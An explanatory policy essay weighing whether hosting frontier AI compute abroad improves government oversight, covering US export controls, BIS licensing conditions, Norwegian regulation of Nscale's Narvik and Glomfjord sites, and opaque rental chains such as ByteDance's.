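The unenforced US AI Diffusion Rule created an export control on the weights of some advanced models, and the November 2026 rule removed that category from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as Morrison Foerster note. A lab may therefore need a licence to send chips to an unlisted Emirati company but generally no specific licence to copy its best model onto Microsoft's machines nearby.

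### Does hosting abroad help oversight?

Some argue that governments supervise foreign sites more closely than domestic ones. The host government can inspect the building, and the chips may need a US export licence, which BIS can refuse or withdraw. A cluster in West Virginia has no foreign regulator, and its chips need no export licence because they never leave the country. On this view, the US government has more control over a frontier lab's hardware in Abu Dhabi than in the United States.

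There is good evidence that the licence can change behaviour. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies while it was trying to secure American chips, and the Chinese lab Moonshot cancelled a rental in Indonesia within weeks of the November rule. But both cases were about who could own or use the chips, and neither company had to show what model anyone was training.

The host government has done less. Norway warned Nscale that it could be fined over a missing waste-heat study at Narvik, and the country's grid operator has paused new reservations for data centres. The pause was a forceful intervention, but neither measure dealt with what an AI model might do. The host government can add a safeguard against dangerous uses of AI only if it asks about them.

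The other side argues that hosting abroad divides responsibility among so many parties that no authority can see the whole arrangement. Glomfjord is the best documented example. The Norwegian site used American chips and had a British operator. Its customer was a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent, and an Australian bank acted for the lenders. The public did not learn of ByteDance's involvement until 15 months after Nscale signed the loan.

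The example is limited because governments may have known more than they published, and the rental was apparently legal, so none of them had a clear duty to investigate. Norway's requirement to keep customer records also began only in July 2026. Its security service could now ask Nscale for the name of the Singaporean subsidiary, but it would still have to trace the parent company and ask someone else what the chips were doing.

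Renting also causes much of the division, even within one country. Fluidstack's site in Louisiana involves four companies, all American, and none of them sees everything. But one American court could order all four to produce their records, while an investigator at Glomfjord would need help from several countries.

The first side has the better case on export control, because BIS can ask for conditions on foreign sites that it has no similar occasion to impose on domestic ones. The second side is more convincing on supervising what labs build, at least under the rules in force in December 2026. Hosting a cluster abroad involves additional companies and governments, but none of them is required to find out which model the lab is training.

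BIS could change part of this without a new law. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can already restrict cloud access as a condition of a chip licence, and it could probably require usage records or inspections in the same way. But it can do so only where a licence is needed. Sites in Norway and Britain are generally exempt unless they serve large Chinese customers, and G42 and Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027. The US government has therefore given up its best opportunity to ask how capacity is used at most of the sites where frontier labs rent it abroad.
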